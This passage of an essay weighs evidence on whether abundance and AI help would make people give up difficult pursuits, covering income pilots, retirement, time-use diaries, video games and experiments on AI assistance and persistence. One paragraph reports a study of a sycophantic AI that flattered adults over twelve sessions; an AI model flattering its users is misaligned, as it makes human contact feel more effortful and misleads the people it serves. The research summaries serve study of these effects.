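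Recipients also reported better well-being in the first year, but it then returned to the comparison group's level. It is less clear whether guaranteed income generally reduces employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, reports an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised American pilots. But only four of those pilots paid 500 people or more, so I would not use that average to dispute the fall in employment found in OpenResearch's large and careful trial.

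### Retirement and unemployment

Retired people come closest to abundance. Most have an income for life, and nobody expects them to look for a job. But they are older and less healthy than the population as a whole, and can regard their leisure as earned.

Retirees mostly do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. They also describe a study by Wang in which about 70 per cent of retirees had much the same well-being as before they retired. About 25 per cent felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5 per cent steadily improved. Wang found no group whose well-being fell permanently, though the sample included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring. These findings count against Schopenhauer, who would have expected the boredom to last.

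Retirees' cognitive abilities fare less well. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and concluded that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later research in the United States and Britain found the same. The usual explanation is that mental abilities decline when people use them less. If that is right, many people don't replace the mental demands of their jobs with equally demanding pastimes, which is some of the best indirect evidence for the motivational claim. It is indirect because researchers test abilities such as word recall, and someone whose recall is declining can still be getting better at a difficult pastime such as painting.

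A hedonist will see little wrong with a satisfied retiree who has become a bit less sharp, but a perfectionist will see a loss. Retirees' sense of purpose also tends to fall slightly, although it often rises among people who leave poorly paid or physically hard jobs. Retirees who volunteer tend to have sharper minds and better moods, even at only an hour or two a week. Some of this difference is probably because healthier people volunteer more.

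Whether people choose to stop working makes a large difference to their well-being. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that ill health, an employer or a relative's needs forced them out, and their well-being suffers much as it does in unemployment. Similarly, in a comparison by Ciciolla and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, the mothers who fared worst were those who stayed at home but wanted a job.

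The classic study of forced idleness comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went there in the early 1930s and found that people had much more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. But the villagers were also poor, so fear about their next meal, rather than idleness itself, may explain why they read less.

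Jahoda later argued that a job brings five benefits besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in a collective purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because lack of money leaves them unable to plan their lives. When Creed and Macintyre tested both ideas on unemployed Australians, financial strain was the best predictor of low well-being. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted well-being, but social contact and regular activity didn't. Abundance would remove the financial strain, and a choir or a climbing club could supply at least some of the other benefits.

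Still, unemployment does serious harm. Chan and colleagues cite research on plant closures in Denmark, which found that workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs, despite the country's generous welfare state. But idleness may explain little of the harm. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, yet their day-to-day moods are about as good. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and began to count as retired, their life satisfaction rose significantly, though their income and routine barely changed.

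The difference was that they were no longer expected to have a job. British research supports this explanation, since it finds that unemployment hurts people less when their partners or neighbours are unemployed too. If nobody were expected to work, this part of the harm should fade. That would make idle people happier, but it wouldn't give them a reason to attempt anything difficult.

### Status and busywork

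Citizens of the Gulf states have lived partly on oil wealth, somewhat as other people might one day live on the output of machines. Their governments shared this wealth mostly by giving citizens jobs. In 2001, most of these governments each employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private employees, and that many young Gulf citizens would rather wait for a government job than take a private one.

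Those posts typically came with lighter workloads, but also with better pay and more security, so they would attract ambitious people as well as those who wanted an easy job. None of this research covers what people did after their short workdays. It does illustrate Tocqueville's worry about dependence. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies and often responded to citizens' objections with more repression.

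When machines took over much of the housework, people at first found more of it to do. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how American housewives with washing machines and vacuum cleaners aimed for whiter shirts and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Stevenson thinks many of them felt a "meaning gap" because they were constantly busy with things that no longer seemed necessary. In time, large numbers of women moved into education and paid work. That is an encouraging sign of their ambition, but they could move into roles where other people needed them, and people made redundant by automation might not have that option.

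In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier thinks people without work tend to pursue status instead. Her first example is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The duc de Saint-Simon lived in comfort amid one of the most brilliant cultures in Europe, and spent much of his life on disputes about precedence, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. People went to the theatre to see who else was there. Collier also cites the historian Antoine Lilti's view that conversation in even the famous salons was mostly political gossip.

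Her second example is Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern city. Hardly any had jobs, and they spent much of their time raising money for the opera, the symphony and hospitals. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. Few cared much whether it achieved anything, and one admitted, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Collier considers their lives pleasant but small. She concludes that people need the respect of their peers above all, and that without jobs they will get it from family and class, which makes them conformist and unwelcoming to outsiders.

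Neither group drifted into passive leisure. Intrigue at Versailles took patience, memory and nerve, and Saint-Simon pursued his lawsuits persistently. He is a counterexample to premise 3 and probably to premise 2, yet few people would want his life. His elaborate schemes might even score well on Hurka's theory. He seems to have lacked a goal worth the trouble, and people under abundance could likewise keep striving, but for silly things.

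Collier's examples are also selective, as she partly concedes. Courtiers lived under a king who kept them out of government, and memoirs of court life naturally focus on the court. Other people with private incomes did serious work. Charles Darwin never needed a salary and spent eight years dissecting barnacles before he published *On the Origin of Species*. Henry Cavendish, one of the richest men in England, measured the density of the Earth with a delicate apparatus that he had to watch through a telescope. Edith Wharton and Marcel Proust had family money and wrote some of the best novels of their time.

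We remember these people because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the heirs who achieved nothing comparable. Russell guessed that there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen for each Darwin. Still, the successful ones show that comfort needn't destroy ambition. They also fit Tocqueville's view that secure people attempt great things when those things can matter. Darwin had a question that nobody had answered, while Saint-Simon had little to compete for except rank. If machines had made human effort redundant, one might have answered Darwin's question before he did.

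### Money and purpose

Stevenson uses a Gallup poll that asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, but they were less likely to say their lives had such a purpose or meaning, as might be expected if wealth made people aimless.

Religion seems to explain the negative link between income and meaning, which disappeared when the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener took account of how religious each country was. In Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, or sense of what makes life worth living, although income matters less for ikigai than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life are more closely tied to ikigai than income is. Overall, money seems to have little effect on people's sense of purpose.

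Marinescu argues in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that wages push people to go to work, but nothing comparable pushes them toward whatever would make their lives worth living. Retired volunteers manage without such a push, though many of them had a working lifetime to get into the habit of turning up.

A sense of purpose is also different from a difficult goal. A grandmother who lives for her family may have plenty of purpose without wanting to master anything, while a chess player who has stopped improving may have a very difficult goal and wonder why she bothers.

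### The missing measurement

Only a few of these studies come close to testing the claim about motivation. Vivalt and colleagues measured time spent on self-improvement and counted new businesses, and Jahoda's team counted library loans. Both sets of results are discouraging, but Vivalt's participants had a modest, temporary income and Jahoda's had lost nearly everything. For the people with the most freedom, such as multimillion-dollar lottery winners and heirs to large fortunes, researchers mostly recorded whether they still had jobs.

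A better study would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask winners of large and small prizes what demanding pursuits they had taken up since winning, how long they had kept at them, and what they had finished. Because chance decides the size of the prize, any difference between the groups would probably be due to the money. Researchers would have to wait several years, since people give up new pursuits gradually, and ask about hobbies as carefully as economists have asked about pay.

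Chan and colleagues suggest studying another group, the "financial independence, retire early" movement, whose members save hard so that they can stop working decades earlier than most people. Many of them are young and healthy enough to attempt almost anything, and they chose to stop working. But anyone who can live on a fraction of their salary for fifteen years already has unusual self-discipline. If such people spent their forties climbing mountains or playing in string quartets, we couldn't assume that other people would do the same.

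## Does free time drift toward passive entertainment?

Nearly everyone has some free time, though few people could save hard for fifteen years and retire at forty. The best evidence on premise 3, the prediction that freed time will go to passive leisure, comes from time diaries, in which ordinary people account for a whole day, activity by activity. American researchers have collected them regularly since the 1960s.

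### Sixty years of diaries

The economists Aguiar and Hurst compared American time-use diaries from 1965 to 2003 in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007). Men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week, mainly by doing less paid work, and women gained roughly four to eight, mainly by doing less housework. Most of this time seems to have gone to television. The political scientist Robert Putnam wrote in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans gained about six hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 1995 and spent almost all of it watching TV.

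Television still takes up about half of Americans' leisure time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that people aged 15 and over had 5.16 hours of leisure a day in 2025 and spent 2.61 of them watching television. PPC Land reports an analysis by a trade body for video advertisers, which found that video had taken up more than half of leisure time for four years running. Games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, while socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. Sport and exercise took about 20 minutes and reading 16.

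The survey records only a person's main activity, so it misses the scrolling people do during dinner or a film. It also classifies some demanding pastimes as something other than leisure. An evening class counts as education, singing in a church choir as religion, and growing prize roses as household work. Playing the cello does count as leisure, but the published tables group it with other minor leisure activities.

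People without jobs had about two and a half more hours of leisure a day than people with jobs. Television accounted for 64 per cent of the difference, and sport and exercise for only about four minutes of it. This is weaker support for premise 3 than it looks, because many people without jobs are retired, ill or still at school, and differ from workers in more than their free time.

### Hours lost in the Great Recession

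In the recession that began in 2007, many Americans lost working hours they hadn't chosen to give up. A simple comparison of time diaries from before and during the recession suggests that about 80 per cent of the lost hours went to leisure. But leisure was already rising before the recession, so to remove this trend, *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) compared states where working hours fell a lot with states where they fell less.

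Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis estimated that for every ten hours of lost work, people spent about three more on housework, shopping and other unpaid work, and about five more on leisure. Sleep took more than two of those five hours, and television only about one. Exercise and sport took roughly half an hour, education another half hour, and hobbies such as arts and writing about twelve minutes. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), the published version of their paper, gives the same overall split between housework and leisure.

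So television gained about as much time as exercise, education and hobbies combined. That is much less gloomy than the comparison between people with and without jobs. But people in a recession are often short of money, and many expect to work again soon, so they have reasons to cook at home or take a course that people living under abundance might not have.

### Better games, less work

Good enough entertainment can also draw people away from work. American men aged 21 to 30 went from 38.4 hours of paid work a week in 2004–7 to 36.6 in 2014–17, while their time on video games and other recreational computing rose from 3.3 hours to 6.1. They might have played more because they had less work, or worked less because the games had improved. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*.

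They first estimated how people divide up extra leisure. A "leisure luxury" is an activity that takes up a growing share of leisure time as leisure increases, as yachts take up a growing share of spending when income rises. For young men, 1 per cent more leisure went with about 2.5 per cent more computer time, 1.2 per cent more television and 0.5 per cent more socialising. If a young man with 61 hours of leisure a week, including some sleep and meals, gained six more hours, or about 10 per cent, his computer time would rise by about 50 minutes and his television time by about two hours. Television would gain more time despite its smaller percentage increase because he already watches so much of it.

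The researchers then used sleep, meals and personal care as a baseline, assuming that these hadn't become much more enjoyable in ten years. Young men's time on them rose by 6.7 per cent. Computer time responds about 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so extra leisure alone should have raised it by about 22 per cent, to roughly four hours a week. It rose to 6.1 hours. The researchers attribute the other two hours to better games and devices, although their method can't distinguish better games from a growing taste for them.

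Better games make an hour of free time worth more, which affects the decision to work in the same way as a pay cut. The researchers estimated that better computer leisure had made young men's free time 2.5 per cent more valuable. Using standard estimates of how people respond to pay, they calculated that this would reduce young men's work by 2.2 per cent, or about 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the fall in their working hours. They found no such effect among men aged 31 to 55, whose computer time hadn't risen.

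Aguiar and colleagues stress that most of the sharp drop in work during the recession itself had other causes, such as a lack of jobs. They also couldn't tell whether games are habit-forming. Their study measures paid work rather than difficult goals, which is a more important limitation for premise 2. Young men's time on exercise, reading, hobbies and other minor leisure activities fell by only about 0.3 hours a week, too little to distinguish from no change, while their television time fell by 1.6 hours. The extra gaming therefore seems to have replaced television and paid work more than it replaced hobbies.

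### Choosing what one values less

Economists would normally conclude that a man who plays more because games have improved is better off. Entertainment makes his life worse by his own standards only if he chooses it over something he values more.

In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), the economist Tibor Scitovsky offered one explanation for why free time might drift toward passive entertainment. He distinguished comfort, which comes from removing pain and strain, from the pleasure of stimulation, which comes from novelty and challenge. Anyone can enjoy a soft chair, but people need skill to enjoy much of the best stimulation, such as serious music or chess, and acquiring that skill can be dull. Scitovsky thought American education taught people how to produce things and neglected how to enjoy them, so they bought comfort and were then bored. Constant comfort also reduces some pleasures, since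 people who are never hungry enjoy their dinner less.

The diaries fit his theory. In 2025, American adults with advanced degrees watched about two hours of television a day and read for 26 minutes, while those who hadn't finished high school watched 3.3 hours and read for five minutes. But education is also correlated with income and health, so this is only weak evidence that people watch television because nobody taught them to enjoy anything harder.

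People may also choose badly because they give too much weight to the present. Suppose an hour of violin practice involves tedium worth −4 to a woman now and benefits worth 6 later, while a film is worth 1 now. If she halves the value of anything in the future, practising tonight is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she watches the film. But when she thinks about next Tuesday, the tedium and the benefits are both in the future, so she halves both. Practising then is worth (−4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 1, and a film only 0.5. She sincerely plans to practise on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she watches another film, which makes her worse off on a desire theory.

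Companies can make this problem worse. A service funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it has a reason to play the next video automatically and offer an endless feed. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid Americans to use social media less for a while, and found that they still used it less after the payments stopped. People also used it substantially less when they could set limits on their own future use. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that is right, people would choose most of their present use even with perfect self-control.

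### Are people worse off for watching?

In *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (2007), Bruno Frey, Christine Benesch and Alois Stutzer found that heavy television viewers in a large European survey were less satisfied with their lives. They argued that people watch more than is good for them because they lack self-control and television offers immediate pleasure for almost no effort. But people may also watch more because they are lonely or unhappy.

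The link was stronger among people whose time was especially valuable, such as the self-employed, who give up more by watching television. This supports the idea that the harm comes from what people miss while watching. It also makes the study hard to apply to abundance. If nobody needed to earn money, people would no longer give up income to watch television, but they could still miss the chance to learn the violin.

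*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) provides better evidence about cause and effect. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, which showed almost nothing but entertainment, reached some parts of Italy before others. People who could watch it as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less active in civic life as adults. People with early access were also more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran in 1994.

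Children don't choose when a broadcaster reaches their town, so it is harder to attribute this result to less able people watching more. It still doesn't show whether they attempted fewer difficult things. Television also doesn't always have this effect. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied its uneven spread across the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, and found that watching it before school age, if anything, slightly raised children's later test scores. The effect probably depends on the programmes and what the children would otherwise have done.

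Newer media let people leave anything that bores them. Tam and Inzlicht's *Fast-Forward to Boredom* reports seven experiments with 1,223 people suggesting that this often doesn't make them less bored. In the first, 140 Americans spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones. They typically skipped to the next video eight times with the dull set and four times with the interesting one. In a second study, people predicted that switching would make watching less boring.

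The next experiments tested that prediction. Medical Xpress (2024) describes one in which people watched a ten-minute video and, separately, spent ten minutes skipping around a fifty-minute video. People who switched between or within videos were more bored and less satisfied, and found the experience less meaningful. Switching increased boredom even when students chose videos they liked on YouTube. The results were less clear when the researchers used online articles and recruited people from outside universities.

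These experiments show that people can be wrong about what will entertain them, and can repeat the mistake every few seconds. But Tam and Inzlicht recommend becoming immersed in the video rather than doing something harder. The woman in the earlier example, who spent ten years watching excellent films, may have watched them the way Tam and Inzlicht recommend.

### Runners, singers and chess players

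Many people still choose difficult things in their free time. More than 1.1 million people applied to run the 2026 London Marathon, up from about 840,000 the year before, for a race with around 60,000 runners. Online chess has kept growing. The language-learning app Duolingo reported more than 50 million daily users in 2025, so the methods apps use to hold people's attention can also keep them practicing a language.

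These numbers overstate the effort involved, since entering a ballot takes a few minutes and a language lesson can be just as short. About half a million people finished marathons in the United States in 2016, or roughly one adult in 500. The US Chess Federation has about 100,000 members, fewer than one American in 3,000. Less exclusive pastimes attract many more people. Chorus America estimated in 2019 that about one American adult in six sang in a choir, though it represents choirs and its estimate may be high. On an average day in 2025, 23 per cent of Americans did some sport or exercise, though many of them probably only went for a walk.

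Each demanding hobby therefore attracts only a minority of people, but quite a large share may have at least one. Averages don't show how large that share is. If 5 per cent of adults spent twenty hours a week on a difficult hobby and everyone else spent none, the national average would be an hour a week, or less than nine minutes a day. The group could double in size, greatly changing the lives of everyone who joined, and the average would rise by only another nine minutes or so a day.

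### Tired workers, demanding games and snobbery

Russell's reply to the pessimists is that workers choose easy leisure because they are tired. Comparing weekdays with weekends and holidays in the 2025 diaries gives a rough check. Employed people had 3.5 hours of leisure a day on weekdays and 5.9 on weekends and holidays. They spent 46 per cent of the extra time watching television, 23 per cent socialising, and about five minutes on sport and exercise. People socialise more on their freer days, but they aren't much more active.

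Weekends may be too short for people to recover from work, and they are too short to learn an instrument, so retired people show better how people use ample free time. Americans aged 65 to 74 watched 4.2 hours of television a day, 61 per cent of their leisure, and exercised for about 20 minutes, the same as the population as a whole. Retired people spend a larger share of their leisure on television than workers do, which suggests that tiredness from work is not the main explanation. But some of them are in poor health, and most grew up with television, so a generation with different habits might use retirement better.

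A better reply is that some screen time isn't passive. Video games can take planning, quick reactions and months of practice. In *World of Warcraft*, for example, dozens of players may have to coordinate their moves to defeat one enemy. If young men gave up television for games like this, they moved from passive toward effortful leisure, contrary to premise 3. Other games require little more than tapping. The diaries group both kinds in one category, along with board games. Aguiar and colleagues admit that the apparent boom in video games could in principle be a boom in board games such as Scrabble.

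Contempt for television may also be snobbery. Eighteenth-century moralists said much the same about novels, which parents now encourage their children to read. Watching an opera takes no more exertion than watching a football match, and either audience may understand a great deal about what it sees. Viewers also enjoy television. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked 909 working women in Texas to reconstruct the previous day, the women reported enjoying television more than cooking or looking after their children.

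Snobbery is a fair charge against critics who simply dislike popular programmes, but not against Allcott and his colleagues, who measured how far people fail to do what they themselves want. Nor is it a fair charge against perfectionists, who can object to watching thirty hours of opera a week at home for the same reason they object to thirty hours of soap operas.

### AI video and companions

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of short AI-generated videos. Such feeds could eventually give every viewer an endless supply of videos made to their taste, and AI companions could do something similar for conversation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't report time spent on AI videos or companions separately in its 2025 results, so the national time-use diaries can't yet show whether either has replaced harder activities.

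EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* estimates that the average American adult will spend 16 minutes a day on AI platforms such as ChatGPT in 2026, and the average active user will spend 32. This time has added to people's use of other media rather than replacing it. The typical uses EMARKETER mentions are writing, coding and research, which suggests that much of this time isn't passive leisure. Its estimate of total media use, 13 hours and 26 minutes a day, is believable only if it includes use at work and counts time twice when people use two devices at once.

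In the study of young men, a decade of improvement in games and devices reduced their work by an estimated 50 minutes a week, a noticeable but modest drop. But those men lost pay for every hour they took off. People who didn't need a wage would have less reason to limit their time on entertainment, and AI may improve entertainment faster than games consoles did.

### How far does this hold for whole societies?

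For the average American, premise 3 is mostly right. In nearly every comparison, people spent a large part of their extra free time watching television and little of it on sport, hobbies or study. The main exception is the recession, when they spent most of the extra time that didn't go to television on sleep and housework.

The rise in television watching after 1965 doesn't show that people are giving up difficult pursuits, as premise 2 predicts they will. Most of the people who filled their new leisure with television had previously spent that time on work or housework, and they kept roughly the same hobbies. The diaries suggest that with abundance, most people would spend much more time on passive leisure and slightly more on everything else, while a minority would use the time for something hard.

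Most of this evidence comes from one country with an unusually large entertainment industry, and leisure habits differ a good deal between countries. In a 2009 OECD comparison of its members, television took up nearly half of leisure time in Mexico but only about a quarter in New Zealand. New Zealand is much richer, so wealth alone doesn't make people spend more of their leisure watching television.

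## Does help from AI make people give up sooner?

Time diaries show what people choose to do, but not whether they keep going when an activity gets difficult. A man who spends his evenings learning to program can now ask an AI to write any part he finds hard. If that help makes him give up sooner when he works without it, premise 2 could be true even for people who take up demanding pursuits.

### Fractions and reading

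*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, American adults worked through twelve fraction problems. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so these people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

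The people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and someone bad at fractions could easily solve three with AI. They therefore dropped 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users. If they had dropped the same share of both groups, they would have dropped about 44 more AI users. If those 44 had solved none of the last three problems, the remaining AI users would have solved about 75 per cent of them, much the same as the controls. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that keeping weaker people in the AI group could explain most of the gap.

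Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in a larger second experiment. They tested everyone on three easy fractions beforehand and excluded people based only on that test and an attention check, which removed about 12 per cent of each group. They also gave the controls a panel of worked examples and later took it away, so that both groups lost a form of help. Of the 585 people who remained, AI users solved 71 per cent of the final problems and controls solved 77 per cent. AI users skipped 10 per cent and controls skipped 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

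The decline was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the control group.

People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the decline. The few who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the controls, presumably because they were already keener or better at fractions. The groups had scored about equally on the easy test, but three easy fractions are a poor test of who likes a challenge. If AI had no effect on the other users, the whole six-point gap must come from the 61 per cent who asked for answers, which makes their loss roughly ten points.

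The third experiment used reading questions of the kind found in American college entrance tests. After five questions with or without AI, people answered three alone. The 85 AI users got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the 83 controls got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent. (The researchers also counted an answer as a skip if it came within five seconds, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.)

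### Unable or unwilling?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But people are also more likely to skip a problem they don't know how to solve, and the controls had just practised on a dozen similar ones. One of the final three fraction problems was identical to an earlier one. Participants who had copied their answers could have been as willing to work as the controls but less prepared.

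The reading experiment is better evidence of a change in willingness, because five practice questions can't improve an adult's reading much. But it is also the smallest of the three experiments, and people who had used AI still attempted 92 per cent of the questions.

Other research shows more clearly that AI can get in the way of learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students, at a large high school in Turkey according to PsyPost. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 earned grades 48 per cent higher than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower when both groups later worked alone. A second version, designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127 per cent and did little harm to later grades. KQED reports that it gave hints instead of answers, and that its users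 did no better on the later test than students who had practised alone. The study measured performance, so it doesn't show whether students became less willing to try.

An experiment with logic puzzles separates ability from willingness somewhat better. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues. Some could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, and the researchers varied the size of this deduction. People asked for help about twice as often when the deduction was small. Later, without help, those who had been offered the small deduction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI, but they placed as many objects correctly.

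So they had apparently learned less, but they worked longer to make up for it instead of giving up. Unlike Liu's participants, they earned a bonus for correct answers. People may persist despite weaker skills when something depends on the result, and skip problems when nothing does. If so, abundance looks more like Liu's experiment. But hardly anyone would choose to work on fractions, and under abundance people could choose what to work on.

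Wu, Belem and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help. Among people who spent similar shares of their time thinking, how often they asked made no difference. Here too, people chose how long to think, so those who thought longest may have been the ones who enjoyed the puzzles.

### Why unaided work might feel worse

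Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. The first is that AI shifts their reference point. Once somebody has watched a machine solve problems in seconds, five minutes of her own work seems slow and laborious, though the problem is no harder than before. So she asks for help again, which makes working alone seem harder still.

The second is lost self-knowledge. People learn what they are capable of by struggling with something and sometimes succeeding. Someone who always asks AI for help never finds out that she could have solved the problem in another ten minutes, so when she gets stuck without it, she has no reason to think it's worth continuing.

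The experiments measured neither mechanism, but other evidence bears on both. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and their co-workers ran four studies with more than 3,500 people, described in an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. People did a task such as writing an email or a performance review, with or without AI, and then a different task without it. The AI was ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). On average, those who used AI for the first task reported an 11 per cent drop in intrinsic motivation and a 20 per cent rise in boredom when they then worked alone. Those who did both tasks without AI stayed about the same.

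Missed practice probably doesn't explain the drop in motivation, because the second task was different from the first. People also felt more in control when they went back to working alone, which, according to self-determination theory, should have raised their motivation. That it fell anyway fits a shifted reference point, where the second task seemed dull after an easier and faster one. But these are ratings of how people felt, and someone can be bored by an email and still finish it.

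Talking with AI may similarly make time with other people feel like more effort. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study of 1,400 adults, some of whom talked with a flattering AI over twelve sessions. If people come to find their friends hard work compared with a chatbot, they could come to find their hobbies hard work too.

The evidence on how people judge their own ability after using AI is less consistent. Liu's explanation requires them to underestimate themselves, or at least to be unsure, but Bastani's students overestimated how much they had learned with AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Overconfidence should make people more willing to attempt the next problem, at least until they fail at it.

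### When stopping early makes sense

People may also stop sooner because further work would achieve less. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels. The artists had up to 150 minutes for each picture and could win large cash prizes for the best work. Most of them could use an AI image generator for the second picture. Experts used recordings of the work to score each picture as it stood at fifteen-minute intervals.

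With AI, the artists took fifteen minutes to reach a score of 53 out of 100, compared with an hour without it. After about an hour, further work with AI hardly improved their scores. Access to AI made artists stop 24 minutes earlier on average, and many stopped after about an hour.

Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, but their analysis suggests that artists were as willing as before to spend time improving a picture, and that AI changed how much extra time improved it. In both conditions, artists tended to stop when the last 15 minutes had improved the picture little, and a given drop in improvement made them about equally likely to stop with or without AI. About 64 per cent produced a better picture with AI than they had without it. Most of those who did worse had also spent less time.

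This matters for mastery because AI now improves a learner's early attempts the most. Artists who worked for the full 150 minutes did about equally well with and without AI, so excellence still took as long as before. But with AI they could have a respectable picture after fifteen minutes, so the remaining two hours brought less improvement. An artist who loves drawing may not mind, but one who draws to have a good picture has less reason to continue, like the woman in the earlier example who ordered her bookshelf from a machine.

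Some students also weigh their effort against how quickly AI could do the work. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students taking an introductory programming course. One who found coding exciting said it was sometimes demoralising to spend so long on something "an AI could do" in about three seconds. Another asked why anyone would spend an hour on an assignment that ChatGPT could finish in ten minutes.

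The student whose question gave the paper its title complained instead that classmates who used AI could unfairly get higher grades for less work. This discouragement might fade under abundance, because grades would matter less to people who were learning to program for pleasure. But abundance wouldn't remove the worry of a student who hardly used AI and felt awkward putting in the effort when somebody could point out that a machine would have done it.

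Twelve of the thirteen said they valued learning through effort but also felt tempted to avoid the effort. Seven of them set limits on their AI use and kept to them, such as using it only to check finished work. Several of these were students who saw effort as part of who they were, or who enjoyed the craft. "I want to code too!" one said. The other five used AI more than they thought was good for them. One admitted wondering, "Do I know this, or is it just AI doing it for me?"

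Those five still wanted to learn but took the shortcut anyway, so on a desire theory AI may have made them worse off, much as an endless video feed does for someone who keeps meaning to practise the violin. But this is a small group of volunteers, and the interviewer showed them a video of AI writing code before asking how AI affected their motivation. We can't infer from them how common the temptation is, though we can learn what it is like.

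### Friction and washing machines

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, argue that people lose more than skill when AI removes "friction", the difficulty they meet while pursuing a goal. They say friction is often frustrating but also shows people where they are going wrong. They think a moderate amount helps people learn, makes what they do feel meaningful, and teaches them to persevere, while too much overwhelms them. They compare a hiker with a chairlift passenger who reaches the same summit but misses the climb that made it worth reaching.

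They also fear a vicious circle in which machines get better, people's own efforts seem inadequate by comparison, and people therefore try less, get less out of trying, and depend on the machines more. This resembles Liu's shifting reference point, and it reverses the learned industriousness that Eisenberger described.

Zohar and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if friction is so good for us, we should wash our shirts by hand. Washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers remove effort too, and nobody sensible wants to give them up.

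They reply that AI differs from earlier inventions in two ways. It takes over intellectual and creative work rather than physical or clerical work, and it removes far more difficulty. A washing machine spares people tedium that would have taught them little, but a chatbot also spares them the useful difficulty of working out what they think.

The point about intellectual work is weak, because earlier tools took over some of that work too. Calculators took over mental arithmetic, and cameras took over much of portrait painting. Physical effort can also matter as much as mental effort, as it does in climbing. The paper's own evidence counts against the distinction as well. People in Inzlicht's experiments found it meaningful to add 3 to each digit of a number, which is a clerical task, so effort could presumably make chores like laundry feel meaningful too.

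The distinction between useless and useful difficulty is more promising. It resembles Hirji's distinction between difficulties that belong to an activity and difficulties that get in its way. But whether a difficulty is useful depends on what the person is trying to do. Finding the bug in a program is part of the point for someone who wants to become a programmer, but it gets in the way of a biologist who needs one graph. AI removes both kinds of difficulty. The washing machine may have done so too, since some people may have taken pride in washing well. On this version of the argument, the problem is using AI for the wrong things. Zohar and colleagues more or less accept this when they say they are concerned about our relationship with AI, not AI itself.

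They could better answer the objection by pointing to how much AI can do. When machines took over the laundry, there were other difficult and useful things to do, and American housewives eventually turned to them. A machine that does nearly every intellectual job leaves fewer such things, at least for people who want their efforts to be needed. This answer makes the objection much less damaging, but it isn't an argument against AI for people like the violinist, whose goal includes doing the thing herself.

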